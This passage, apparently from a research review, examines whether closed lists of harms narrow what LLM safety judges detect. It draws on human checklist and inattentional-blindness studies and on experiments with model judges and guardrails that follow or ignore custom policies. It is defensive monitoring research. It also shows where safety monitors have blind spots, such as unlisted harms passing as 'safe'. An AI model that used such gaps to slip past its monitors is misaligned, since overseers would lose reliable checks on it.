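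If the incomplete list did harm, it may have done so when students chose a final diagnosis from the possibilities they had thought of. Assuming that every student who gave the right final diagnosis had also written it down as a possibility, students who thought of the right answer went on to choose it 77% of the time with no ready-made list (53 out of 69) and 65% of the time with the incomplete one (43 out of 66). Kämmer and colleagues did not test this difference, and it may be due to chance. Still, a model judge could fail in the same way if it mentioned the grandmother's call in its reasoning but then based its verdict on the listed harms.

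The test made omissions easier to overcome in two ways. Kämmer and colleagues warned the students that the list might not contain the right diagnosis and told them to add their own ideas. They also used typical presentations of common emergencies. In the easiest case, pneumonia, 91% of final diagnoses were correct. Leaving pneumonia off a list probably does little damage, since a medical student will think of it anyway, but leaving off a rare possibility might do more.

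Students whose list lacked the right diagnosis were still about ten points more confident than the control group on the adjusted estimate (P = .007). The increase was almost the same when the list included the right diagnosis, so students' confidence did not show that their list was missing something. Some of the increase may have come from writing things down, since students who made their own lists were also about six points more confident than the controls, though that difference was not significant.

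The people who used the incomplete list did not stop early, but spent longer on each case than anyone else, perhaps because they were trying to fit the patient to 17 wrong diagnoses.

A list can also cause errors by adding possibilities. An issue brief from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues with medical students. A list of suggested diagnoses improved the students' accuracy in difficult cases, but checklists reduced it in easy ones. If a student's first diagnosis is right, further suggestions can only lead her to replace it with a wrong one.

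The brief also covers checklists of general questions, such as "what else can it be?", and most of the studies it cites found that these had no significant effect on accuracy. Kämmer and colleagues got a similar result when they asked students to write down alternatives, with 53% correct compared with 49% in the control group. These results suggest that people often have little to add when asked an open question, so adding one may not make up for an incomplete list.

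### Probability estimates

The best-known evidence that people neglect what a list omits comes from an experiment about cars, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published in 1978 and describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). The experiment used a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to break a failure down into its possible causes.

College students saw a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "All Other Problems". The instructions said that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many delays each branch would account for. Two other groups did the same task with three of the named branches missing.

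A student who kept the missing causes in mind would have moved their share to "other". In the full tree, students gave 0.078 of the total to "other", 0.195 to the starting system, 0.144 to the ignition and 0.051 to mischief. With those last three branches gone, "other" should have received

0.078 + 0.195 + 0.144 + 0.051 = 0.468

but it got only 0.140. Most of the missing share went to the branches that were still on the page, and the battery's portion rose from 0.264 to 0.432.

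| Group and missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have received | What it received | Portion of the missing share that reached "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 0.078 | 0.468 | 0.140 | 16% |
| Students; battery, fuel system, engine | 0.078 | 0.611 | 0.227 | 28% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 0.060 | 0.441 | 0.215 | 41% |

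The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. But the mechanics did better than the students in the last column, which is calculated from the study's figures. They moved 41% of the missing share to "other", while students who saw the same incomplete tree moved 16%. Only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and 16 the incomplete one, so the difference could be due to chance, but expertise may have helped somewhat.

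A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw an incomplete tree judged failures to start, from all causes, to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. This may be the more worrying finding for someone writing a list of harms, because it suggests that an incomplete list can make the overall danger seem smaller.

All these figures are probability estimates, though, and people can give too little to "other" without overlooking anything. Suppose someone starts by dividing the 100 delays equally among the branches shown, then adjusts. If "other" stands for three missing branches, she will assign it too few delays, even if she has ignition faults in mind.

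Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- Availability: people don't think of causes that the tree leaves out.
- Ambiguity: people think of a missing cause but assign it to one of the remaining branches, because the categories have blurred edges.
- Credibility: people trust the tree's designer to have included everything important, so they assume that whatever is missing must be rare.

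To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story to make the fault tree more or less credible. They also observed which causes people came up with and, separately, how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, made worse by any ambiguity the designers couldn't remove from the causes or categories. Credibility explained none of the effect, even though people had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree should contain.

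The availability result supports the idea that lists narrow what judges notice, because people never thought of some of the missing causes. Ambiguity is less serious for a safety judge, because a judge that reports the loss of the grandmother's call as a kind of "injury" has still caught the harm, though in the wrong category. The credibility result may not apply to models. A model trained to apply whatever list it receives, as Llama Guard was, may ignore unlisted harms because of that training, which the people judging fault trees did not have.

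### Choosing an answer and recalling words

Survey researchers have found that listing options strongly affects which answers people choose. For a 1987 paper, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. When the question was open, only 2.4% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. Another group heard those four problems as options, with an invitation to name a different one, and 60% picked one of the four.

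At most 40% of the second group can have named a problem of their own, although the great majority did so when they had no list. The rest probably hadn't forgotten about unemployment or crime. They may have taken the options as a hint about the sort of answer the interviewer wanted, or settled for the first acceptable one. The experiment therefore shows that a list can change what people say, but not that it changes what they notice. Respondents could also give only one answer, as in the *AgentDoG* labelling prompt, so anyone who chose a listed problem couldn't also name an unlisted one.

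The invitation to name another problem did little to prevent the effect. An "other harm" entry in a judge prompt might help just as little, but this would need to be tested on models.

Memory experiments come closer to showing how a list could narrow what people think of. In 1968 the psychologist Norman Slamecka had people learn lists of words, then showed some of the people part of the list as a reminder. They recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who got no reminder. Seeing some words had apparently made the others harder to recall, rather than just making people prefer the words they were shown.

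A list of five harms might likewise make it harder to think of a sixth. But Slamecka's participants had to retrieve the missing words from memory, whereas a judge has the phone records and the family calendar in front of it. Part of the judge's task is to recognise that a daily call matters. Slamecka's result applies mostly to the other part, which is thinking of the kinds of harm a plan could do.

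### Risk ratings and diagnoses

Auditors use lists of warning signs, or "red flags", to decide whether a company's accounts may be fraudulent. Karen Pincus reported in 1989 that auditors with a red-flag questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform range of warning signs than auditors without one. But when the case involved fraud, those with the questionnaire rated the fraud risk lower. In a 2004 study by Stephen Asare and Arnold Wright, 69 auditors assessed a company from a real enforcement case, and those who used a standard risk checklist gave lower risk ratings than those who didn't.

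Narrowing could explain both results if the strongest evidence of fraud was not on the list. But a long list can lower a risk rating even when an auditor notices that evidence. After answering "no" to a page of questions about warning signs, she may feel that the company looks fairly clean. Risk ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

*An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* (Cwik, Papen and colleagues, 2016) reports a related pattern among psychotherapists. The researchers asked 475 therapists in Germany to diagnose three written cases, one each of major depression, generalised anxiety disorder and borderline personality disorder. All the therapists chose from the same 12 diagnoses or said that the patient had no disorder. For about half of them, clicking on a diagnosis opened a checklist of its symptoms, and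 they had to mark whether the case description included each one. They could then keep the diagnosis or try another.

The checklists reduced false diagnoses. The odds of adding a disorder the patient didn't have, relative to getting the case exactly right, were 2.6 to 5.3 times as high without a checklist, depending on the case. But therapists with checklists were much more likely to decide that the depressed patient had no disorder at all, with odds about 20 times as high relative to the correct diagnosis. That estimate is very imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 100), and this error did not increase significantly in the other two cases.

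In the depression case, the checklists led to fewer false alarms and more misses, as a stricter decision threshold would. Cwik and colleagues suggest that therapists who were unsure about a single symptom became more conservative and made no diagnosis. The description met the criteria for depression but contained nothing to satisfy the one for suicidal behaviour, so a therapist working down the list would have been unable to tick at least one box.

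The therapists missed depression even though it was one of the 12 options. The checklist seems to have made them require more evidence for it, and the *AgentDoG2* definition of psychological harm might have the same effect for that harm.

The therapists with checklists were also more confident in their diagnoses in all three cases, including the one where they missed the disorder more often. This result should be treated with some caution because 357 of the 834 people who responded did not finish the survey. The dropouts left groups that differed in age and experience, so the researchers had to correct for those differences statistically.

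### Noticing

The most direct evidence on whether attention narrows comes from studies that ask people whether they saw something, since estimates and verdicts can change for many reasons. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while attending to another task. In the classic demonstration, people count the passes in a video of a ball game, and about half miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the scene.

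In the 2013 chest-scan version that Wolfe recalls, Drew and colleagues asked radiologists to search for lung nodules. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of 14 papers, reports that the gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, and that eye tracking showed more than half of the radiologists who missed it had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too.

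Radiologists never need to find gorillas, so the result might not apply to dangers they are trained to recognise. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, therefore used a real scan of a patient with lung nodules, swollen lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 cm across. Fifty radiologists read a practice scan and then six others, the last of which was always this one. The researchers told them to click on every nodule of at least 3 mm and did not mention other abnormalities. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the last scan had seemed different, whether it contained any other medically relevant finding, and whether it showed signs of breast cancer or swollen lymph nodes.

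In a second study, 30 other radiologists read the same scan and one normal scan online. They answered "Which abnormalities are present in this case" by ticking boxes for lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, or no major findings.

| | Missed the breast mass | Missed the swollen lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Told to mark nodules | 66% | 30% |
| Given a list that named both | 3% | 10% |

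Two-thirds of the radiologists who were looking for nodules missed the tumour, although it was easy to see for anyone looking for it. Those who missed it had about as many years of practice as those who found it, and chest specialists did no better than the rest.

This is the strongest human evidence that a narrow instruction can make an expert miss a serious danger. But because the second group's list named the tumour, we can't tell how much of the gap came from asking only about nodules and how much from mentioning a breast mass. To separate the two effects, the study needed another group of radiologists who were simply asked what was wrong with the patient.

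Other evidence suggests that being told what to look for helps considerably. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, in which neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists instructed to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. The routine reading was fairly open-ended, yet it missed many lesions that were found in the targeted search.

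The two groups in *The invisible breast cancer* also worked under different conditions. The first had to find and click on 11 nodules in the critical scan, so satisfaction of search, the tendency to miss further abnormalities after finding one, may have contributed to the misses. The first group also answered from memory, whereas the second answered about each case while reading it. The direct questions may even have inflated the first group's detection rate, since two of the 17 radiologists who said that the scan showed breast cancer had just said that they noticed no other medically relevant finding.

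Two other experiments with CT scans count against narrowing. In the first, Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues (2013, *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest*) had 15 residents and fellows read 51 chest scans, 24 of which contained subtle nodules. The readers were poor at detecting the nodules in a general search, when some scans also contained other abnormalities. They did substantially better in a separate session, when those abnormalities were absent and the task was in effect to look for nodules.

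Focusing on nodules therefore helped readers find them. We can't tell from that session whether it also made them miss other abnormalities, because the researchers had removed the ones they had added. In a further session, the added abnormalities were back and simulated computer software pointed out the nodules. Accuracy for nodules rose a great deal, and the readers were no worse at detecting the rest. This suggests that drawing attention to one kind of finding doesn't always take it away from others.

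The comparison with a list of harms is loose because software that marks the nodules saves the reader from searching for them, while a category in a judge prompt adds something to search for. The readers had also seen the same scans in an earlier session.

The other contrary result comes from an experiment with abdominal scans, also led by Williams, which Hults and colleagues review. The researchers told 18 radiologists that the patients were liver donors and 19 that they were kidney donors. Both groups saw four normal cases, two cases with abnormal livers, and two with abnormal kidneys. The radiologists searched the donor organ more thoroughly but did not detect significantly more abnormalities there than in the other organ. On average, they found 44% of the abnormalities.

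The wording of the task may explain why the tumour was so easy to miss and the abnormalities in the other organ were not. The radiologists reading abdominal scans had to report any region that concerned them, so mentioning a liver or kidney donor gave them a priority without excluding anything. This resembles the *R-Judge* prompt that tells a model to "especially focus on" certain risks. The radiologists marking nodules could only click on nodules, which is closer to a closed list. However, the two experiments were quite different, and the abdominal one was small. Hults and colleagues add that its participants probably expected to find things outside the organ in question, since reporting incidental findings is part of a radiologist's job.

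Hults and colleagues count only the first surprise as a clean test of inattentional blindness, because a participant who has spotted one surprise, or answered a question about one, will be on the lookout for more. Most of the medical studies in their review either didn't follow this rule or didn't report enough detail to show that they did. Researchers who test a language model can avoid this problem more easily, by presenting each plan in a new conversation with no trace of the earlier ones.

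Laboratory work that Hults and colleagues summarise suggests that people are more likely to notice something unexpected when it resembles what they are looking for. When people track black shapes and ignore white ones, they notice an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reverses when they track the white shapes. Location may also matter. Hults and colleagues suggest that radiologists searching for nodules inside the chest wall missed the breast tumour more often than the swollen lymph nodes because the tumour lay outside it. If model judges behave similarly, a list that names security and privacy might make them only slightly more likely to miss an unlisted harm involving stolen data, but much more likely to miss one involving a grandmother who no longer gets her morning call.

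## Does a model judge follow its list or its training?

A list of harms can narrow a judge's attention only if the judge uses the list, and a language model might not. Developers train most large models to recognise and refuse dangerous requests, so a model already tends to classify certain kinds of content as safe or unsafe before it reads any instructions. This tendency is its trained prior. If the prior determines the verdict, the judge will flag familiar harms whether or not they are listed, and deleting a category will change little. But a judge that relies on the list may miss any harm its author forgot to include.

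### Thirteen judges, five definitions

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether model judges follow their list of harms or their training. Ten of the 13 judges were general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The other three were specialised safety judges: Llama Guard 4, Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard.

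The main test set contained 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and two English sets served as checks. Human annotators had recorded whether each request touched on misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, or violence and hate, and how severe it was. The researchers could use those records to work out the right answer under any definition of "unsafe", and they tried five.

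| Definition in the prompt | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | Whatever the judge thinks is unsafe |
| Standard | Severe content in any of the five categories |
| Variant A | As standard, but all self-harm content is safe and all sexual content is unsafe |
| Variant B | Any mention of the five categories, even neutral information |
| Ball sports | Any mention of a ball sport, and nothing else |

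Removing the standard definition changed average accuracy by no more than about 0.02. The judges had apparently already learned that definition, or a very similar one. When the definition changed, they mostly gave the same verdicts as before. Variants A and B should have changed more than 15% of verdicts on the multilingual requests, but the judges changed about 5%, and their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

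The first result doesn't rule out that lists narrow what judges flag, because the annotations covered only listed harms and so couldn't show whether judges missed others. Variant A comes closer to testing this, because it exempts self-harm, which the original list included. The low rate of change suggests that judges often kept flagging self-harm, though the average doesn't separate the effect of that exemption from that of the new rule on sexual content.

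Alloula and colleagues describe a verdict as the product of two steps. The judge first forms an impression h(x) of the request x, meaning what kind of harm it involves and how severe it is. It then applies the policy s to that impression:

verdict = g(h(x), s)

Scope restriction happens in the second step, g. Narrowing would happen in the first step, because the list would change what the judge detected, and the impression would be written h(x, s). The equation leaves s out of the first step, so it rules out narrowing by assumption. That is reasonable for a study of whether judges follow policies, but the analysis can't show whether the list also affected what they detected.

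To test whether the judges had misunderstood the new rules, the researchers asked them to sort requests into classes 1 and 2, using the same rules but never mentioning safety. Compliance with the two variants more than doubled. The judges could evidently apply much of what they had ignored, and asking whether something was "safe" seems to have led them to give the answers they learned in training.

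Clearer wording may account for some of that gain. The sorting prompt spelled out which content in each category belonged in which class, whereas variant A described self-harm as "always low severity" and left the judge to infer that it was safe. But three rewordings of the standard prompt made little difference to most judges' accuracy.

The disguise didn't always help, either. For variant A, it raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates on safe and unsafe cases) from 57.5% to 68.1% on the multilingual requests. For variant B, it lowered balanced accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4% when the judges assessed chatbots' answers to those requests.

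Judges differed a good deal in how readily they changed their verdicts. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most flexible and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Judges that adapted to one variant tended to adapt to the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. More flexible judges were not consistently more or less accurate under the standard definition, so a developer can't tell from a judge's benchmark score whether it will follow a custom list.

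New facts helped more than new rules, at least when the judges had little information about the subject. On 194 English requests based on slang and events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, by 0.06. For the phone-line plan, a note that the morning caller is a housebound grandmother might therefore help more than an extra category in the prompt.

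### When only ball sports are unsafe

The ball-sports definition is a closed list that omits every real harm. Its prompt told judges that any mention of a ball sport was severe, that mentions of other sports were not, and that "content unrelated to sports is always safe."

Alloula and colleagues first tested judges on 240 harmless chatbot answers: 100 about ball sports, 40 about other sports and 100 about subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges scored above 95%, but Llama Guard and Nemotron did considerably worse. Llama Guard's result is surprising because Inan and colleagues trained the original version to ignore categories missing from its prompt.

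The judges then applied the same definition to the multilingual requests, many of which were dangerous. None of the requests mentioned sport, so the correct answer under that definition was always "safe". Most judges labelled every request "safe", including the dangerous ones.

This result shows only scope restriction, although it looks like an extreme case of narrowing. A judge that detected every dangerous request would still have had to label them all safe, because the prompt required it. The judges also had to answer "YES-UNSAFE" or "NO-SAFE" with no explanation, so there is no record of what they detected.

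The judges that broke the rule are more informative. By the stated definition, the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, got 15% to 45% of the samples wrong, and Nemotron got more than 15% wrong. These judges called requests unsafe that had nothing to do with sport. Where those requests were harmful, the judge probably noticed the harm even though its list excluded it. The error rates seem to cover all 779 requests, only 310 of which are unsafe by the standard definition, so a judge that was wrong on 40% of the 779 could have flagged nearly all the real harms. It could also have flagged some harmless requests, and the published rates don't separate the two.

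Studies differ on whether such a verdict is an error. Alloula and colleagues count it as one because the judge departed from its instructions. Zhao and colleagues, whose predictive guardrails were discussed earlier, give the predictor only part of the safety policy in some conditions but still score the system on the rules it never received. By that standard, the judges that followed the ball-sports rule failed completely.

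### Removing only the rule that matters

*LPG* (2026), a paper on guardrail models, includes a test that is much closer than the ball sports prompt to a harm list with one missing entry. For each unsafe sample, the researchers deleted the rule it violated and kept all the others, so the correct answer became "safe".

Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons before answering switched in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guardrail, switched in only 36%. Reasoning made the model follow its list more closely, so more unlisted violations got through. As with the ball sports, we can't tell narrowing from scope restriction by the verdicts alone.

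Removing all the rules had a very different effect here than in the study by Alloula and colleagues. The models defaulted to "safe", and their F1 scores fell from between 27% and 57% to below 6%. Presumably many of these samples broke rules that a model wouldn't think of unless someone wrote them down. A model given an open-ended prompt would miss those violations too, so a closed list can't be the reason they are missed.

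Developers can also train a judge to follow whatever list it receives, as Inan and colleagues did. A more recent guardrail, *SingGuard* (2026), has a built-in taxonomy of more than 80 kinds of risk, but its training data also include other policies, with the labels changed to match. If that training works, it should make the judge more useful to a company with unusual rules, but less likely to catch harms that those rules omit.

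### Strict and lenient policies for agents

Judges of agents seem far more responsive to their instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five models records of agents at work from the benchmarks *R-Judge* and ASSEBench. The policy had six criteria, including fraud, unauthorized sharing of user data, and consequential actions the user had not verified.

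One test used a strict and a lenient version of the policy. Under the strict version, sharing data with anyone was unsafe unless the user had authorized that exact recipient, and the judge was to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. Under the lenient version, sharing was unsafe only if there was clear evidence that the user had not authorized the recipient, or significant harm from the disclosure, and the judge was to lean towards "safe".

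In another test they changed only the layout, by moving exceptions from the middle of a rule to a section at the front. Three annotators confirmed that each rewrite meant the same as the original. Because models sometimes change their answers for no reason, the researchers also ran identical prompts several times and subtracted that background rate:

excess changes = changes after the rewrite − changes on identical reruns

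| Judge | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Excess changes after moving exceptions | Changes on identical reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 6.4% | 0.7% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies, all but one went from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges were clearly responding to the policy. But both versions listed the same six kinds of harm and differed only in how much evidence they required and in the default answer. The test therefore shows that wording can shift a judge's decision threshold, but not how a judge treats a harm that neither version mentions.

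In tests by Weng and colleagues, real changes of policy altered 32% to 71% of verdicts, while layout changes that left the policy's meaning intact altered 6% to 9% in three judges and had no clear effect in the other two. Their conclusion that judges react to both with "comparable strength" overstates these results. Still, the layout changes produced some strange verdicts. In one case, the judge called an agent's correct refusal of an illegal request unsafe on every run, then called it safe once an irrelevant exception had moved to the front.

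A researcher could easily mistake effects of that size for narrowing. If deleting a category changed 6% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, that would be less than the change from running the same prompt twice. Deleting a category also alters the layout, so a fair test would compare it with deleting another category of about the same length.

### Reversing a criterion

If a judge follows its criteria, reversing a criterion should reverse the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations with answers by Gemma and 1,000 with answers by LLaMA. A language model rewrote each grading criterion to mean the opposite, and the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, assessed the same answer under both versions. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

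Random guessing would have scored 50%. Qwen2.5-7B scored lower because it usually marked the answer as failing both the criterion and its opposite, which happened in 82.4% of Gemma's cases and 64.7% of LLaMA's. If it had been applying a fixed standard of good medical advice, we would also expect it to pass some good answers under both versions, but it did so in 0.8% of Gemma's cases and 3.1% of LLaMA's. It seems mostly to have tended to reject answers regardless of the criterion.

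A second experiment points to the same weakness. The researchers kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge one answer designed to satisfy it and one designed to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing, and both wrong in 17.8%. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that unclear criteria or badly constructed answers may have caused some of these failures. Still, results from a judge this poor at recognizing whether an answer meets a criterion reveal little about whether better judges follow their lists.

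The size of the model may matter. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) selected rubric criteria that matched human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, which raised average accuracy across three judges from 65.0% to 68.6%. But the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, did worse with the improved rubric than with no rubric.

### Checks that decide almost everything

The strongest evidence that judges follow their lists comes from a task where training gives them little help in finding the right answer. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had models grade reports on the security of invented companies' cloud systems. The judge saw the report, an inventory of the system and a series of yes-or-no checks, and a report passed only if every answer was yes. Of the 72 reports in the first experiment, 24 were correct and 48 contained a planted flaw.

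The judge passed 95.8% of the correct reports when it used six checks written by hand, but only 4.2% when it used 12 checks written by a model. Replacing the judge with a larger or smaller model changed these rates by only a few percentage points, though all three judges were Claude 5.5 models and another family might differ more. The model-written checks failed so many correct reports mainly because they required things the task did not, such as advice on how to fix a problem.

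Even a reasonable-looking list can become strict in this way. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and the errors are independent, the share that passes all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

To test what happens when a problem is unforeseen, Asgari and colleagues also added one more real weakness to each of the 12 inventories without telling whoever wrote or revised the checks. Reports that had been correct now omitted that weakness, so a good judge should have failed them.

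| Checks given to the judge | Unforeseen omissions caught |
|---|---|
| Hand-written checks | 0% |
| Checks including an open question about every other real weakness | 100% |
| The same checks, after a model turned the open question into a list of expected items | 25% |

This result is striking for anyone who writes harm lists, though each percentage rests on only 12 reports. The judge could find the missing weakness when a check prompted it to look, but usually failed to report it when the checks covered only what their author expected. However, a judge that can answer only numbered questions has nowhere to record an unlisted omission, so it might have detected the omission in all 12 reports.

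Removing the checks did not solve the problem. When the models were asked only whether each report was correct, Claude Sonnet passed every report that left out one of the planted findings, Haiku passed 83.3% of them, and Opus passed 75.0%.

The models did apply standards of their own in this task when the instructions were vague. One prompt asked for scores from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as completeness. When a report needed a 5 on every quality to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The models' standards also affected the checks they revised, so a judge that follows a list faithfully may still be enforcing the preferences of the model that edited it. After Opus had reviewed the hand-written checks four times for gaps and ambiguities, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another.

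### Which unlisted harms could a list hide?

The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because only some of the instructions contradicted the judges' training. Variant B and the strict policy for agents both tightened the rules without adding categories, but variant B changed few verdicts and the strict policy changed many. Under variant B, judges had to call plainly harmless requests unsafe, such as a question about where to find resources on self-harm. Weng and colleagues, by contrast, chose half of their 300 ASSEBench records because human labels differed under strict and lenient standards, although such records make up only about a tenth of the benchmark. The trained prior is probably weak in borderline cases, so an instruction about what to do when in doubt can decide the verdict. In the cloud-security task, judges had hardly any prior to overcome.

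Evidence from images fits this explanation. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that models did well under conventional safety policies but much worse under counterintuitive ones, where several had close to zero accuracy. One guardrail marked a museum's firearms exhibit as unsafe even though the policy explicitly allowed historical displays.

Distance from training can't fully explain the results, though, because the ball-sports rule was the oddest of all and most judges followed it. The rule looked nothing like ordinary content moderation, so it may not have prompted the judges' usual answers, much like the task of sorting requests into classes 1 and 2. It also said explicitly that everything else was safe, which may have made it easier to follow. Most harm lists use the familiar vocabulary of safety policies and don't say that everything else is safe. Many don't say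 what to do about an unlisted harm.

The choice of model also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the fewest verdicts between the strict and lenient policies, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was among the least flexible judges in the experiments by Alloula and colleagues. GPT models were near the flexible end in both. The tasks were very different, so this is only weak evidence that two companies could use the same list and have judges that miss different harms.

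Taken together, the results suggest that the risk of narrowing depends on how well the judge knows the missing harm.

| Unlisted harm | With no list | With a closed list |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from safety training, such as encouraging self-harm | The judge usually flags it | Many judges still flag it, unless the prompt clearly excludes it |
| Recognisable but not a standard category, such as the grandmother's lost call | The judge may flag it | The judge may leave it out, so narrowing is possible |
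| Wrong only under a local rule, such as a company's limit on refunds | The judge passes it | The judge passes it, and the list has hidden nothing |

None of these experiments tested the middle row. A benchmark of standard moderation categories would probably show little narrowing, because the judges' training would lead them to flag harms the list left out. A benchmark of company rules would show many misses unrelated to narrowing. The informative cases are harms that a judge reliably reports when the prompt is open-ended but has not been trained to flag under every prompt.

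## Does a narrow instruction make a model leave out dangers it can recognise?

To show that a narrow prompt hides a danger, an experimenter needs dangers that the model reports when the prompt is open. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, built a measure on that requirement. A model gets the same input twice, once with an open instruction and once with a narrow task. Each answer scores 1 if it reports the danger and 0 if it doesn't, and the gap for model m on input i is

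gap(m, i) = R_open(m, i) − R_narrow(m, i)

Shin estimates the gap only from inputs for which the open answer scored 1. If a model doesn't report a danger even when asked for everything, the narrow task can't be the reason it left the danger out.

This selection can create a gap that the instruction did not cause. Suppose a model reports a danger 80% of the time, at random, under either instruction. After dropping the inputs where it missed the danger under the open instruction, its reporting rate on the rest would be 100% under the open instruction but still 80% under the narrow one. The risk is small when a model reports nearly everything under the open instruction, as happened in the main experiment.

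### A second finding in the chest report

Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest images. Each combined one of eight lung nodules with one of eight critical findings, such as free air under the diaphragm or a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with pressure building up in the chest). Shin gave each description to four models under each of three instructions.

| Model | "Report all clinically significant findings" | "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" | "Report only the nodule" |
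|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of critical findings that the model reported. The request for a work-up is the most interesting of the three because it doesn't forbid the model from mentioning anything else. In a repeat of that condition, the models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases. The two OpenAI models completed the work-up but left out the critical finding in roughly 70% to 75% of cases.

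The lowest figures are probably too low. Two language models decided whether each answer reported the finding, and in the main experiment they read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. In the repeat three weeks later, they read whole answers, and the OpenAI models' rates were 19% to 20%. The models may have changed in the meantime, but some findings counted as missing in the main experiment could also have appeared after the cutoff.

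The effect was weaker in 36 descriptions of traffic. When asked about the vehicle ahead, the models still reported a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58% to 97% of cases. When told to report only that vehicle, they still mentioned the hazard in 8% to 33%. Shin thinks the traffic hazards were harder to ignore. If that's right, a model given a narrow instruction might report an emailed password more often than a daily phone call.

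### Counting ribs

In a version with pictures, Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to the left or right side of 12 chest images, making 48 pictures. The narrow task was to count the pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but mentioned it in 96% of cases when asked to describe the image. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the star in 54% of cases when counting and 88% when describing.

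However, the open instruction asked for everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial", which came close to asking for the star. The gap therefore reflects both the narrow task and this hint, much as in the study where radiologists found a breast tumour once a tick-box listed it.

Shin also showed the models images with nothing added. GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of them under the open instruction, but no model did so while counting ribs. The counting task therefore removed both correct and false reports from the OpenAI models' answers. This pattern would appear if a model left all such objects out of its answer, whether or not it had detected them.

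A later check of the pictures found two duplicated scenes and two that weren't X-rays (one was a photograph of old equipment). Excluding them didn't reverse any comparison.

### One question was enough

In another test, Shin varied the number of questions asked about the nodule, using 24 of the chest descriptions. The models reported every critical finding when asked no questions about the nodule, but almost none when asked one. Haiku's reporting rate rose from 0% with one question to 88% with three, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero.

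Answers averaged 189 characters with one question, 1,046 with three and 1,770 with the open instruction. Shin concludes that the breadth of the answer matters more than the number of questions, since a short answer leaves no room for other subjects. A judge that replies "safe" or "unsafe: security" gives about the shortest answer possible. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI models' longer answers also omitted the finding.

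Shin then gave the same 24 descriptions to three larger models. Under the narrow instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the critical finding in 0% to 9% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83% to 96%. GPT-5 never reported it, but it often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned a blank answer. That left only nine usable pairs for the nodule work-up and 21 for the "report only" instruction.

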